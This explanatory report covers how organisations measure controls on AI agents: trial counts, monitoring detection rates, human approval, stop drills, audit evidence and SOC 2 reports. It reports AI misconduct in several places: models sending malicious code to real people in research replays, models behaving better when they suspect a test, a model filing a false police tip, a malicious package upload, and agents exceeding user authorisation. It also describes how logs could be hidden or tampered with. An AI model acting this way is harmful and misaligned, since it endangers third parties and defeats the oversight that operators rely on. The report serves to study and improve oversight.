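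Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case for the institute. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, then let it continue, simulating every response it received so that nothing reached the internet. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

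One added section therefore cut the rate from 100% to 12%, so somebody who deletes such a section while tidying a prompt could invalidate a good test result. A team that tried only five samples with the new section would have had about an even chance of seeing no attack and concluding that the instruction worked.

New tools can invalidate earlier test results by giving an agent another way to cause the same harm. For example, if the insurer's bank adds instant payments through a separate connection, the earlier trials of the payment limit don't cover payments made that way.

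A change voids only the results that depend on what changed. Replacing the model doesn't alter the payment system's code, so trials of the limit still stand, but the insurer has to repeat its trials of the agent's judgement. It can tell which results still hold only if it records the versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings with each one. It also can't pool results from before and after a change that affects them. If 60 runs were clean with the old model in March and 60 with the new one in June, the ceiling for the new model is 4.9%, based on the June runs alone. Pooling all 120 runs would wrongly halve that figure.

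### Behaviour under test

More trials can't help if an agent behaves well because it has noticed the test. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this problem in a larger experiment with eight models and 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a security challenge with a specified target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

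| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
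| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it met or expected obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account, so it might well attack if the attack were easier. The later, more capable OpenAI models attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and the researchers think the rise may be partly because those models overcame such obstacles. A company that relied on GPT-5.5's zero when it upgraded would have badly underestimated the risk of an attack.

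The explanation for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring. But in their reasoning, it and the other newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they keep to what people intend. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training rather than from recognising the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

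Awareness can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack on the assumption that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The institute still recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 called real people simulated while it was attacking them.

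Clean results should be discounted in a way that failures shouldn't, because an agent may behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose that in 240 of the insurer's 300 clean runs, the agent's reasoning mentions that this might be a test. Only the other 60 are evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, and with 60 clean runs the ceiling on its failure rate is 4.9%. The ceiling may need to be higher still, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

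Asking an agent about its rules is a poor substitute for watching it work. In the replays of the July incident, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent could pass a questionnaire on the insurer's payment policy and then break it halfway through a long task.

Testers can make their scenarios look more like ordinary work by using realistic files and removing hints of an exercise. This helps, but it gets harder as models get better at distinguishing tests from real work. The payment limit avoids this problem because the payment system applies the same rule whether or not the agent classifies the situation as a test.

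### When nothing has gone wrong so far

Managers often offer a year without incidents as evidence that a control works. It is usually weaker evidence than a test without failures, because nobody knows how many times the control was needed or how many failures went unnoticed.

Suppose attackers try to get customer files through the insurer's gateway 20 times in a year, the gateway fails 10% of the time, and the insurer notices half of the leaks. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of producing a known incident, so the chance of a year without one is 0.95^20, or 36%. If the insurer instead ran 20 tests against the same gateway and checked every result, the chance of seeing no failures would be only 12%. If no attacker tried, a year without a known incident would be certain, however bad the gateway was.

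The chance of noticing a failure may be much lower than half. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest incident in which its models entered outside systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

A year without incidents has one advantage over a test, because the agents were doing real work and had less reason to suspect an exercise. It is more useful as evidence if the insurer can show that the control had transfers to refuse. A gateway log with 200 refused transfers in the year, and a check of a random sample of the transfers it allowed, would be much better evidence than an empty incident register.

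## Measuring monitoring, human approval and the ability to stop an agent

The insurer's gateway can block only the transfers that its rules cover. For other kinds of harm, the insurer relies on monitoring to detect problems, on managers to reject bad requests, and on staff to stop an agent in time. These controls produce records, such as alerts and approvals, but a harmful action that monitoring misses produces no alert, and a careless approval looks the same in the log as a careful one. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.)

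### What the log contains

Monitoring has four basic measures:

log completeness = actions recorded in the log ÷ all actions taken

detection rate = harmful actions flagged ÷ all harmful actions

false alarm rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ all harmless actions

time to detect = time from a harmful action until a person, or a system able to intervene, recognises it

Log completeness comes first because a monitor can't flag what it never receives. The insurer's gateway logged 49,500 of 52,000 outbound connections in April, or about 95%. That figure excludes the agents on the supplier's platform. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, as Cross (2026) reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*.

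If a log records 95% of an agent's actions and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones in it, the monitor catches about 86% of all harmful actions. This assumes that the missing actions are no more likely to be harmful than the rest, which is doubtful if an attacker can choose where to act.

An entry can also be present but of little use. OpenAI advises that responders should be able to distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that went through. They can't do that from an entry that records only "transfer requested".

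Agents may also tamper with the log. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), of METR, writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but argues that companies should protect the systems that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure. The insurer can test part of this protection by giving a script the same access as an agent and having it try to delete a log entry.

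### Why a count of alerts is not a detection rate

Suppose the insurer's monitor raised 60 alerts in May and 30 in June. The agents may have behaved better in June, someone may have made the monitor less sensitive, or the monitor may have stopped receiving part of the log. Any of these could produce the same drop in alerts, and the number of alerts doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

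Companies nevertheless offer such counts as proof. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check allows or blocks the agent's actions instead of asking the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a blocked action, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. An earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the check's false alarm rate as 0.4%. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996^26).

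To calculate a detection rate, the insurer needs to know how many harmful actions there were, and a seeded test supplies that number. The team plants 50 harmless violations over a month, for example by having test agents open fake customer files unrelated to their assigned claims. The monitor flags 45 of them, a detection rate of 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

The team should follow each seed until a person responds. Of the 45 alerts, the insurer's staff recognise 40 as violations and dismiss the other five as false alarms. Together, the monitor and staff therefore catch 80% of the seeds.

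Known incidents can also help test monitoring. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about. This is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

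Seeds may also be easier to catch than real misbehaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the full auto mode check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so the comparison is rough. The 17% may be too low, because the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which excludes cases that nobody noticed.

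### Nine real alerts among a thousand

A monitor can have a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate and still produce alerts that are almost all wrong. Suppose the insurer's monitor checks 100,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are harmful. It detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

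Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than real ones. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. People often confuse the false alarm rate, which is 1% here, with the share of alerts that are false, which is 99%.

At five minutes an alert, the staff would spend 84 hours a month on review to find nine harmful actions. An analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time, which may be why the insurer's staff dismissed five real alerts.

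The table shows results for other monitors on the same 100,000 actions. The last two rows use the rates Anthropic measured for the auto mode check. The check's first stage is fast and deliberately cautious, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags.

| Monitor | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
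| Detects 100%, 1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Detects 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Auto mode, first stage only: detects 93.4%, 8.5% false alarms | about 9 | 8,500 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages: detects 83%, 0.4% false alarms | about 8 | 400 | 2.0% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold makes the share of alerts that are real nine times larger, while catching every harmful action barely changes it. Auto mode's second stage removes about 95% of false alarms but makes the check miss more harmful actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed action does and how many alerts staff can read.

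The insurer can also reduce false alarms by monitoring fewer actions. If all 10 harmful actions are among the 10,000 consequential ones, checking only those 10,000 would leave 9 real alerts and about 100 false alarms with the same monitor. This benefit is lost if some harm starts with an action that nobody classed as consequential, such as reading a file.

### A false murder tip and 81 days

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on random web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, and included a request for the police to get in touch.

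According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The time to detect was 72 days, and the time from detection to notification was nine days. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Better monitoring could have shortened the time to detect, while the time to notify depended on how quickly Anthropic reviewed the case and contacted the police.

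Anthropic found the tip by reviewing old test transcripts. It started in July with its cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That order makes sense for a team with limited resources, but it meant that the time to detect a problem in a low-risk test depended mostly on the test's place in the review order. Anthropic ended the automated testing process the same day it found the tip.

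Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid it to send in forms. A monitor that checked the model's actions against those instructions might therefore have allowed the tip. A monitor that flagged every form sent to a government website would probably have caught it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic's monitoring was not the reason for it. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tip had reached a detective, the 72 days would have mattered much more.

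The case also shows a problem with average time to detect. If Anthropic had calculated its average at the end of August, the tip would not have counted, because nobody had found it yet. The slowest cases are missing from the average until someone discovers them, so a company with poor monitoring can report an excellent figure.

Seeded tests avoid this because the team knows when each violation happened and which ones nobody caught. Of the insurer's 50 seeded violations, staff recognised 36 within 15 minutes and four later, and missed ten. The insurer should report the 36 out of 50, because an average recognition time would leave out the ten that staff missed.

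The target for detection time should depend on how quickly an agent can do damage. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fortune (2026) reported that the package was available for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. A monitor that took an hour to detect the upload would have been too late.

### What a click on "approve" shows

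When one of the insurer's agents asks to make a large payment and a manager clicks "approve", the record shows that the control operated, since the agent waited and a person responded. It doesn't show whether the manager read the request or would have refused a bad one.

The best public figures on human approval come from Claude Code, which asks the user's permission before running many commands when it is not in auto mode. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests, and had earlier reported 93%.

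A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are reviewing requests carefully. Suppose the insurer's agents send managers 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A careful manager rejects exactly those 30. A careless manager who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate, but on average catches only about one bad request and approves the other 29.

Anthropic suspects that many users click through approval prompts by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast between plans and individual commands only suggests reflexive approval, because users may reject plans over taste, and plans may need more correction than commands do.

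The 97% also leaves out every action taken without a permission request. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A company that reports an approval rate should also report the share of actions needing approval that were sent to a person.

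### Planting bad requests

Planting a dangerous request can show whether people review an agent's requests carefully before approving them. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request ran nothing dangerous.

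The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

These results can also show how much a person adds to the automated check, which is little if the person isn't paying attention. People refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, about 5%. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

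Employees may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had little to lose if something broke. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which probably improved their performance. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. Still, the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while a real attacker would try to make a bad request look ordinary.

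Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

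Human approval can still be useful. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and it conceded in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people should get fewer requests, so they can check the important ones properly.

Over a quarter, the insurer plants 60 bad payment requests among its managers, who reject 33. That is 55%, with a plausible range of 42% to 68%. Each request takes half an hour to prepare and three minutes to review, so the test takes about 33 hours of work.

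Seeding requests also has some less obvious drawbacks. The payment system must void every seeded request, whatever the manager decides, and a mistake there could send real money to the wrong place. Managers who learn to recognize seeded requests will reject them without getting any better at spotting fraud. If the insurer punishes managers who fail the test, they may start refusing everything that looks unusual, so the team should also count the legitimate requests that managers reject.

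The time each decision took is an easier signal to collect. A manager who approves a 12-page claim in two seconds can't have read it. But a longer time doesn't show that the manager did read it, because a request that sat open for ten minutes may have been waiting for them to come back from lunch.

### Stopping the task and cancelling its access

Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials each need their own clock:

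time to stop = time from the order to stop until the last action by the agent, its sub-agents or any service working for it

time to revoke = time from the order until every system refuses every credential the agent held

The time to stop an agent runs until its last action, and the time to revoke its access runs until its old credentials fail, not until someone presses a button. The insurer has to find the last action in the records of the systems the agent used, then try the old credentials on each system. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If such a token lasts an hour, the time to revoke can be up to an hour, however quickly the staff react. Shorter-lived tokens reduce that limit.

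The time before the order to stop an agent also counts, and a company that measures only its total response time can't tell which part to improve. In an incident at OpenAI that Rein cites, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until 2.5 hours after that. Faster detection could have saved at most 18 minutes. In Philadelphia, by contrast, it took 72 days to detect the tip and less than a day to end the test. Anthropic also stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing their transcripts, although the earliest incident dated from January.

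Automatic stops can remove most of the delay. Anthropic built a classifier for its own tests that checks for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

But an automatic stop also acts on false alarms. If the insurer ended a task after every alert in the base-rate example, it would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times to stop nine harmful actions. Instead of ending the task, auto mode blocks only the flagged action and lets Claude look for a safer way to continue. It hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Ending a task immediately makes more sense for rules with very few false alarms, such as a ban on contacting the internet during a test that never needs it.

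### A drill with 20 agents

OpenAI advises companies to run response drills before they give agents broad autonomy, and to include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The insurer draws 20 agents at random from the 430 it can name and, without warning the people on duty, orders them to stop each one. An agent passes if its work has ended and every credential has stopped working within 15 minutes. Seventeen pass. The other three fail in different ways:

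| Agent | Time to stop | Time to revoke | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims letters | 4 minutes | 55 minutes | The file-storage service accepted a token until it expired |
| Fraud checks | 40 minutes | 6 minutes | Jobs already queued with a supplier kept running |
| Garage bookings | 25 minutes | 28 minutes | Nobody on the shift had permission to stop the agent |

If the team had measured only the time to stop or only the time to revoke, 18 of 20 agents would have passed. Only 17 met both targets, because the letters agent missed one and the fraud agent missed the other.

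Seventeen out of 20 is 85%, but with so few agents tested, the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%. At those rates, the insurer would fail to fully stop between 14 and 160 of the 430 agents in time. If it tested 60 agents and 51 passed, the range would narrow to between 73% and 93%. The insurer can start repairs without a larger drill, because all three causes probably affect other agents.

A stop that passes the drill can also interrupt other agents. One of the 17 agents shared a key with three others, so revoking the key stopped all four. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest access that will contain the problem, which is only possible if agents have their own credentials. The insurer should record how many other agents each stop interrupted, because staff will hesitate to use a stop that also shuts down much of the claims department.

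Whether 15 minutes is fast enough depends on the agent. One that settles 40 small claims an hour could make ten payments in that time, plus another ten if staff took 15 minutes to notice the problem. If an agent can send out the whole customer database in one transfer, even a one-minute stop may be too slow, so the insurer has to rely on the gateway to prevent it.

Drills on live agents disrupt real work and can leave payments half finished. Drills on copies are safer, but a copy may not have the same credentials or queued jobs, which caused two of the three failures. A reasonable compromise is to drill live agents at quiet times, with a tested way to restart them, and to run a few drills at night, when fewer people with the right permissions are on duty.

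### What companies say they can do

Surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that many companies would struggle with such a drill. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted for the security company Cequence. Only 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

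Seven of the 202 organisations, or 3.5%, said they most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. The low figure offers limited reassurance because, like an average time to detect, it covers only behaviour that somebody eventually reported or found.

Survey answers about monitoring depend heavily on how the question is worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The second question comes much closer to measuring log completeness. In the same survey, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, so many of these companies are requiring less approval while about half can't fully audit their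 agents.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 87% figure shows that managers want better approval, monitoring and control, but it doesn't measure how many controls fail. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or agent permissions. That answer covers both a missing log and an agent that nobody can stop, so it doesn't show how common either problem is.

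All these figures record what people believe about their own organisations. A company can check its own answer in an afternoon by picking five agents at random, requesting records of everything each one did in the past 30 days, and timing how long the records take to arrive. If it planted a few known actions during that period, it can also check whether the records include them.

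## What counts as evidence and who should produce it

Staff at the insurer tell the board that its repair-invoice agent cannot pay more than 5,000 dollars. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.) The staff might believe this because a colleague said so, or because they saw a demonstration, read a record or tried it themselves. The audit standard AS 2201 ranks these kinds of evidence by how much they ordinarily prove, from least to most: asking people, observing the control in use, inspecting records, and performing the control again.

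### One claim, four kinds of evidence

An auditor starts by asking the agent's owner, who says that the agent's payment limit is 5,000 dollars. The owner may be honestly repeating a design document. The limit may also be only a sentence in the agent's instructions, not a rule in the payment system. Under AS 2201, asking alone never provides enough evidence that a control is effective. Asking five people adds little if they all learned the answer from the same document. Asking is still a sensible first step because the owner can say which system enforces the limit and who can change it.

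Next, the auditor watches an engineer make the agent request 6,000 dollars, and the payment system refuses. This shows that a limit exists, but the engineer chose the amount, route and timing of the test. People rarely demonstrate cases they know are broken and can't demonstrate cases they haven't thought of.

The auditor then inspects the limit's setting, the history of changes to it, and the payment system's list of the agent's 1,840 payments last quarter, the largest of which was 4,980 dollars. These records are better evidence because they cover the whole quarter. However, they are stronger evidence that the agent did not pay more than 5,000 dollars than that it cannot, since it may never have requested a larger payment.

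Finally, the auditor performs the control again, calculating each payment from the 1,840 invoices and applying the limit independently. The auditor's results match the payment system's on 1,837 of them. The other three invoices were for 4,900 dollars plus 8% sales tax, so 5,292 dollars left the bank each time. The payment system checks the amount before adding tax, and its list also shows amounts before tax. After arranging for the bank to void the payments, the auditor uses the agent's credentials to request two payments of 3,000 dollars for the same invoice, and both go through.

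The claim was therefore wrong in two ways. The insurer can truthfully tell the board that the payment system refuses any single payment above 5,000 dollars before tax.

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. Testing the limit on one afternoon doesn't show whether someone raised it in February and lowered it again in March, but the change history does. Records kept by an outsider are often better evidence than anything the company produces about itself. A bank statement is only a record, but it would have revealed the three payments of 5,292 dollars with much less work than recalculating every invoice.

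### What a record of an action should hold

To check a payment months later, an auditor needs to know who authorised it, which agent acted, what the policy check decided, and what happened as a result. For one of the three payments, a usable record looks like this:

| Part | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A claims manager approved this repair for payment on 12 May | Nobody can tell an assigned task from one the agent took on itself |
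| Agent | The repair-invoice agent, under its own identity, with its model and prompt versions | Staff can't tell which agent to stop or which test results apply |
| Policy decision | Payment limit, version 3: 4,900 is below 5,000, so allowed | A payment that passed the check looks the same as one that skipped it |
| Effect | The bank confirms that 5,292 dollars left the account | An attempt looks the same as a completed payment |

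The tax fault is visible in this record because the amount in the policy decision differs from the amount in the effect. A log entry that read "payment approved" would not have shown it. The insurer could automatically compare the two amounts for every payment and find such faults within a day.

These four parts usually come from different systems, so all four need the same reference number. KPMG's guide *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) suggests asking how a company retains and reviews records of agents' actions. If the insurer deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in the autumn can't examine records from the spring.

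### Logs an agent can change

If an agent can edit its own log, the log is evidence only of what the agent left in it. This is true even if the agent deleted entries for a harmless reason, such as freeing up disk space.

The usual remedy is to have the payment system and the gateway write the records, and to store them where the agent's credentials don't work. Engineers can also make changes detectable by chaining the entries together:

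fingerprint of entry n = H(text of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. If someone edits entry 300, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 301's fingerprint. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint, so the insurer should send the latest one every hour to a system that the agent can't reach. Chaining doesn't reveal actions that nobody logged or entries that were false when written.

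Summaries that an agent writes about its own work are weaker evidence than logs, because reading one amounts to asking the agent, the lowest kind of evidence on the auditors' list. Suppose the insurer compares 50 of the agent's daily summaries with the bank's records and finds that 46 match, three leave out a payment that the agent had to retry, and one reports a refund that never went through. Staff could still use the summaries to locate events in a long log. They should also look immediately into any rule violation the agent reports, but they shouldn't be reassured when it reports no problems.

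### Who does the checking

The same test can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who ran it. In a *self-assessment*, the people who run a control judge it themselves. They know the system best and can check it every day, but they also chose the design and will have to explain any failure. A self-assessment is useful for finding faults, but it isn't assurance, which requires a conclusion from someone who doesn't run the control.

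In an *internal audit*, employees who don't run the control examine it and usually report to a committee of the board. They can access live systems and return soon afterward to check again. But they have the same employer as the people they audit, and few internal audit teams have tested many agents.

In an *outside audit*, an independent firm tests the controls and signs an opinion. The firm's reputation and licence depend on that opinion, although the company it audits normally pays the fee. In *certification*, an outside body confirms that a company meets a published standard. The company's customers typically see a certificate with a short statement of scope, but not the tests behind it.

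The insurer would do best to have engineers test the payment limit after every change, internal auditors repeat a sample of those tests, and an outside firm try to get around the limit once a year. Each group should choose the cases it checks. If the engineers choose the payments for the outside firm to examine, the insurer will have paid the firm without getting an independent test.

### What a supplier's SOC 2 report covers

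The insurer asks the supplier that hosts 40 of its agents how it controls them, and the supplier sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a clean opinion. How much the report proves about the agents depends on four details.

*Scope.* The report describes the hosting platform and doesn't mention agents. It covers security and availability but not processing integrity, the optional category for whether a system processes things correctly, so the auditors may never have looked at payments. It also excludes the company that provides the language model. KPMG advises customers to consider whether such subcontractors are significant and, if so, to get their reports too.

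The report covers January to December 2025, but the supplier did not let agents make payments until February 2026. Even if the auditors had tested every payment control on the platform, they could not have tested the one for agent payments.

The auditors' detailed results show that the supplier removed access late for two of 25 departing employees. An auditor can list exceptions like these and still give a clean opinion, so the insurer has to read the detailed results as well. The two late removals matter here if those employees could change the agents' permissions.

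*Controls left to the customer.* The report assumes that each customer sets its own payment limits and reviews what its agents can reach. Auditors call these complementary user entity controls. If the insurer's staff don't know about these controls, they won't perform them, and the supplier's controls may not achieve their purpose. KPMG expects companies to depend more on such controls, carried out by people, as suppliers build AI into their products.

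For payments, the insurer may also need a SOC 1 report, which covers a supplier's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG recommends checking whether the report has specific objectives for agents or covers them only under objectives for the whole system. An agent with a valid account could meet an objective such as "only authorised users can make payments" and still pay the wrong invoice.

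### What an AI certificate adds

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate means an outside body found that the organisation's management system meets the standard. That is good evidence that a supplier has a process for setting payment limits, but the certifier may not have tried to make the supplier's agents exceed those limits. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a check each year, and an agent's model may change several times between checks.

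AIUC-1 comes closer to what the insurer wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for AI agents, created it for agents, and it combines a review of controls with technical tests. The underwriting company has an unusual reason to want honest tests, because it loses money if a certified agent causes a claim, but it also profits if more companies want certificates. The tests cover the agent as its supplier set it up. The insurer's copy has different tools, documents and permissions, and its 5,000-dollar limit probably wasn't tested.

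KPMG says that AI certifications are not the same as assurance over AI risks, and that they generally don't address the specific points where a financial process can go wrong. KPMG sells audits, so it has an interest in that distinction, but the distinction is sound. The insurer can reasonably use a certificate to decide which suppliers to consider, but it needs a test of any particular limit it relies on.

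### The Delve case

These documents are worth something only if somebody did the work behind them. In March 2026, anonymous accusers targeted Delve, an American start-up that sells software for getting through security audits, claiming that hundreds of SOC 2 reports were produced without that work. Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million (Chio, 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*).

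The accusers, who describe themselves as users from several Delve customers, based their case on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to customers' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. The accusers also alleged that conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended and before customers had submitted any evidence.

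*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is the accusers' own account of being a customer. They say that when they first logged in, they could publish a page listing their company's security measures before doing any work, and that the page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never took place. The platform also offered ready-made minutes of board meetings and a risk assessment with ten default risks. In the terms used for the insurer's gateway, these controls would be defined but not put in place.

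The author also admits that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable in one respect, but the company's conduct also gives the author a reason to blame Delve.

Delve denies the allegations. It says it has never signed an audit report, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the accusers call fabricated evidence was standard templates. IANS reports that the accusers also allege Delve steered most customers to a few audit firms, while Delve says customers can choose their own.

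Some parts of the accusation would prove more than others. Accountants use standard wording for a clean opinion, so identical opinions are weak evidence. Shared grammatical errors point to a shared template, which fits both Delve's account and the accusers'. Identical descriptions of different companies' systems would be harder to explain. The timing matters most, because an auditor can't have based a conclusion on evidence that didn't exist yet, though a placeholder conclusion in a draft is different from one that nobody revised before the report was signed. Delve's statement that it never signed a report doesn't settle the matter, because the accusers say it wrote conclusions for others to sign.

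By April, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). That was an investor's business decision, not a finding about the reports. On 21 May, Chio wrote that the allegations remained unproven, even though Chio runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers and so benefits from doubts about SOC 2.

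A customer can protect itself without knowing who is right. IANS recommends asking whether the auditors designed and ran their own tests, what they had access to and when, and whether they have a business relationship with the company that sold the compliance software. It also advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published security claims at random and confirm that each has current evidence. This check is likely to catch widespread fabrication but can easily miss a few gaps. If half the claims had no evidence, checking five would find at least one unsupported claim about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). If only 5% had none, checking ten would find one about 40% of the time.

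### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An accounting firm with a SOC 2 checklist is not equipped to judge whether a new AI model might evade its developer's controls. Since October 2026, the two leading American AI companies have let specialist evaluators work on their premises. The terms of these arrangements show which freedoms an outside evaluator needs, and an ordinary company could include most of them in a contract.

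Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that also tested OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

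OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

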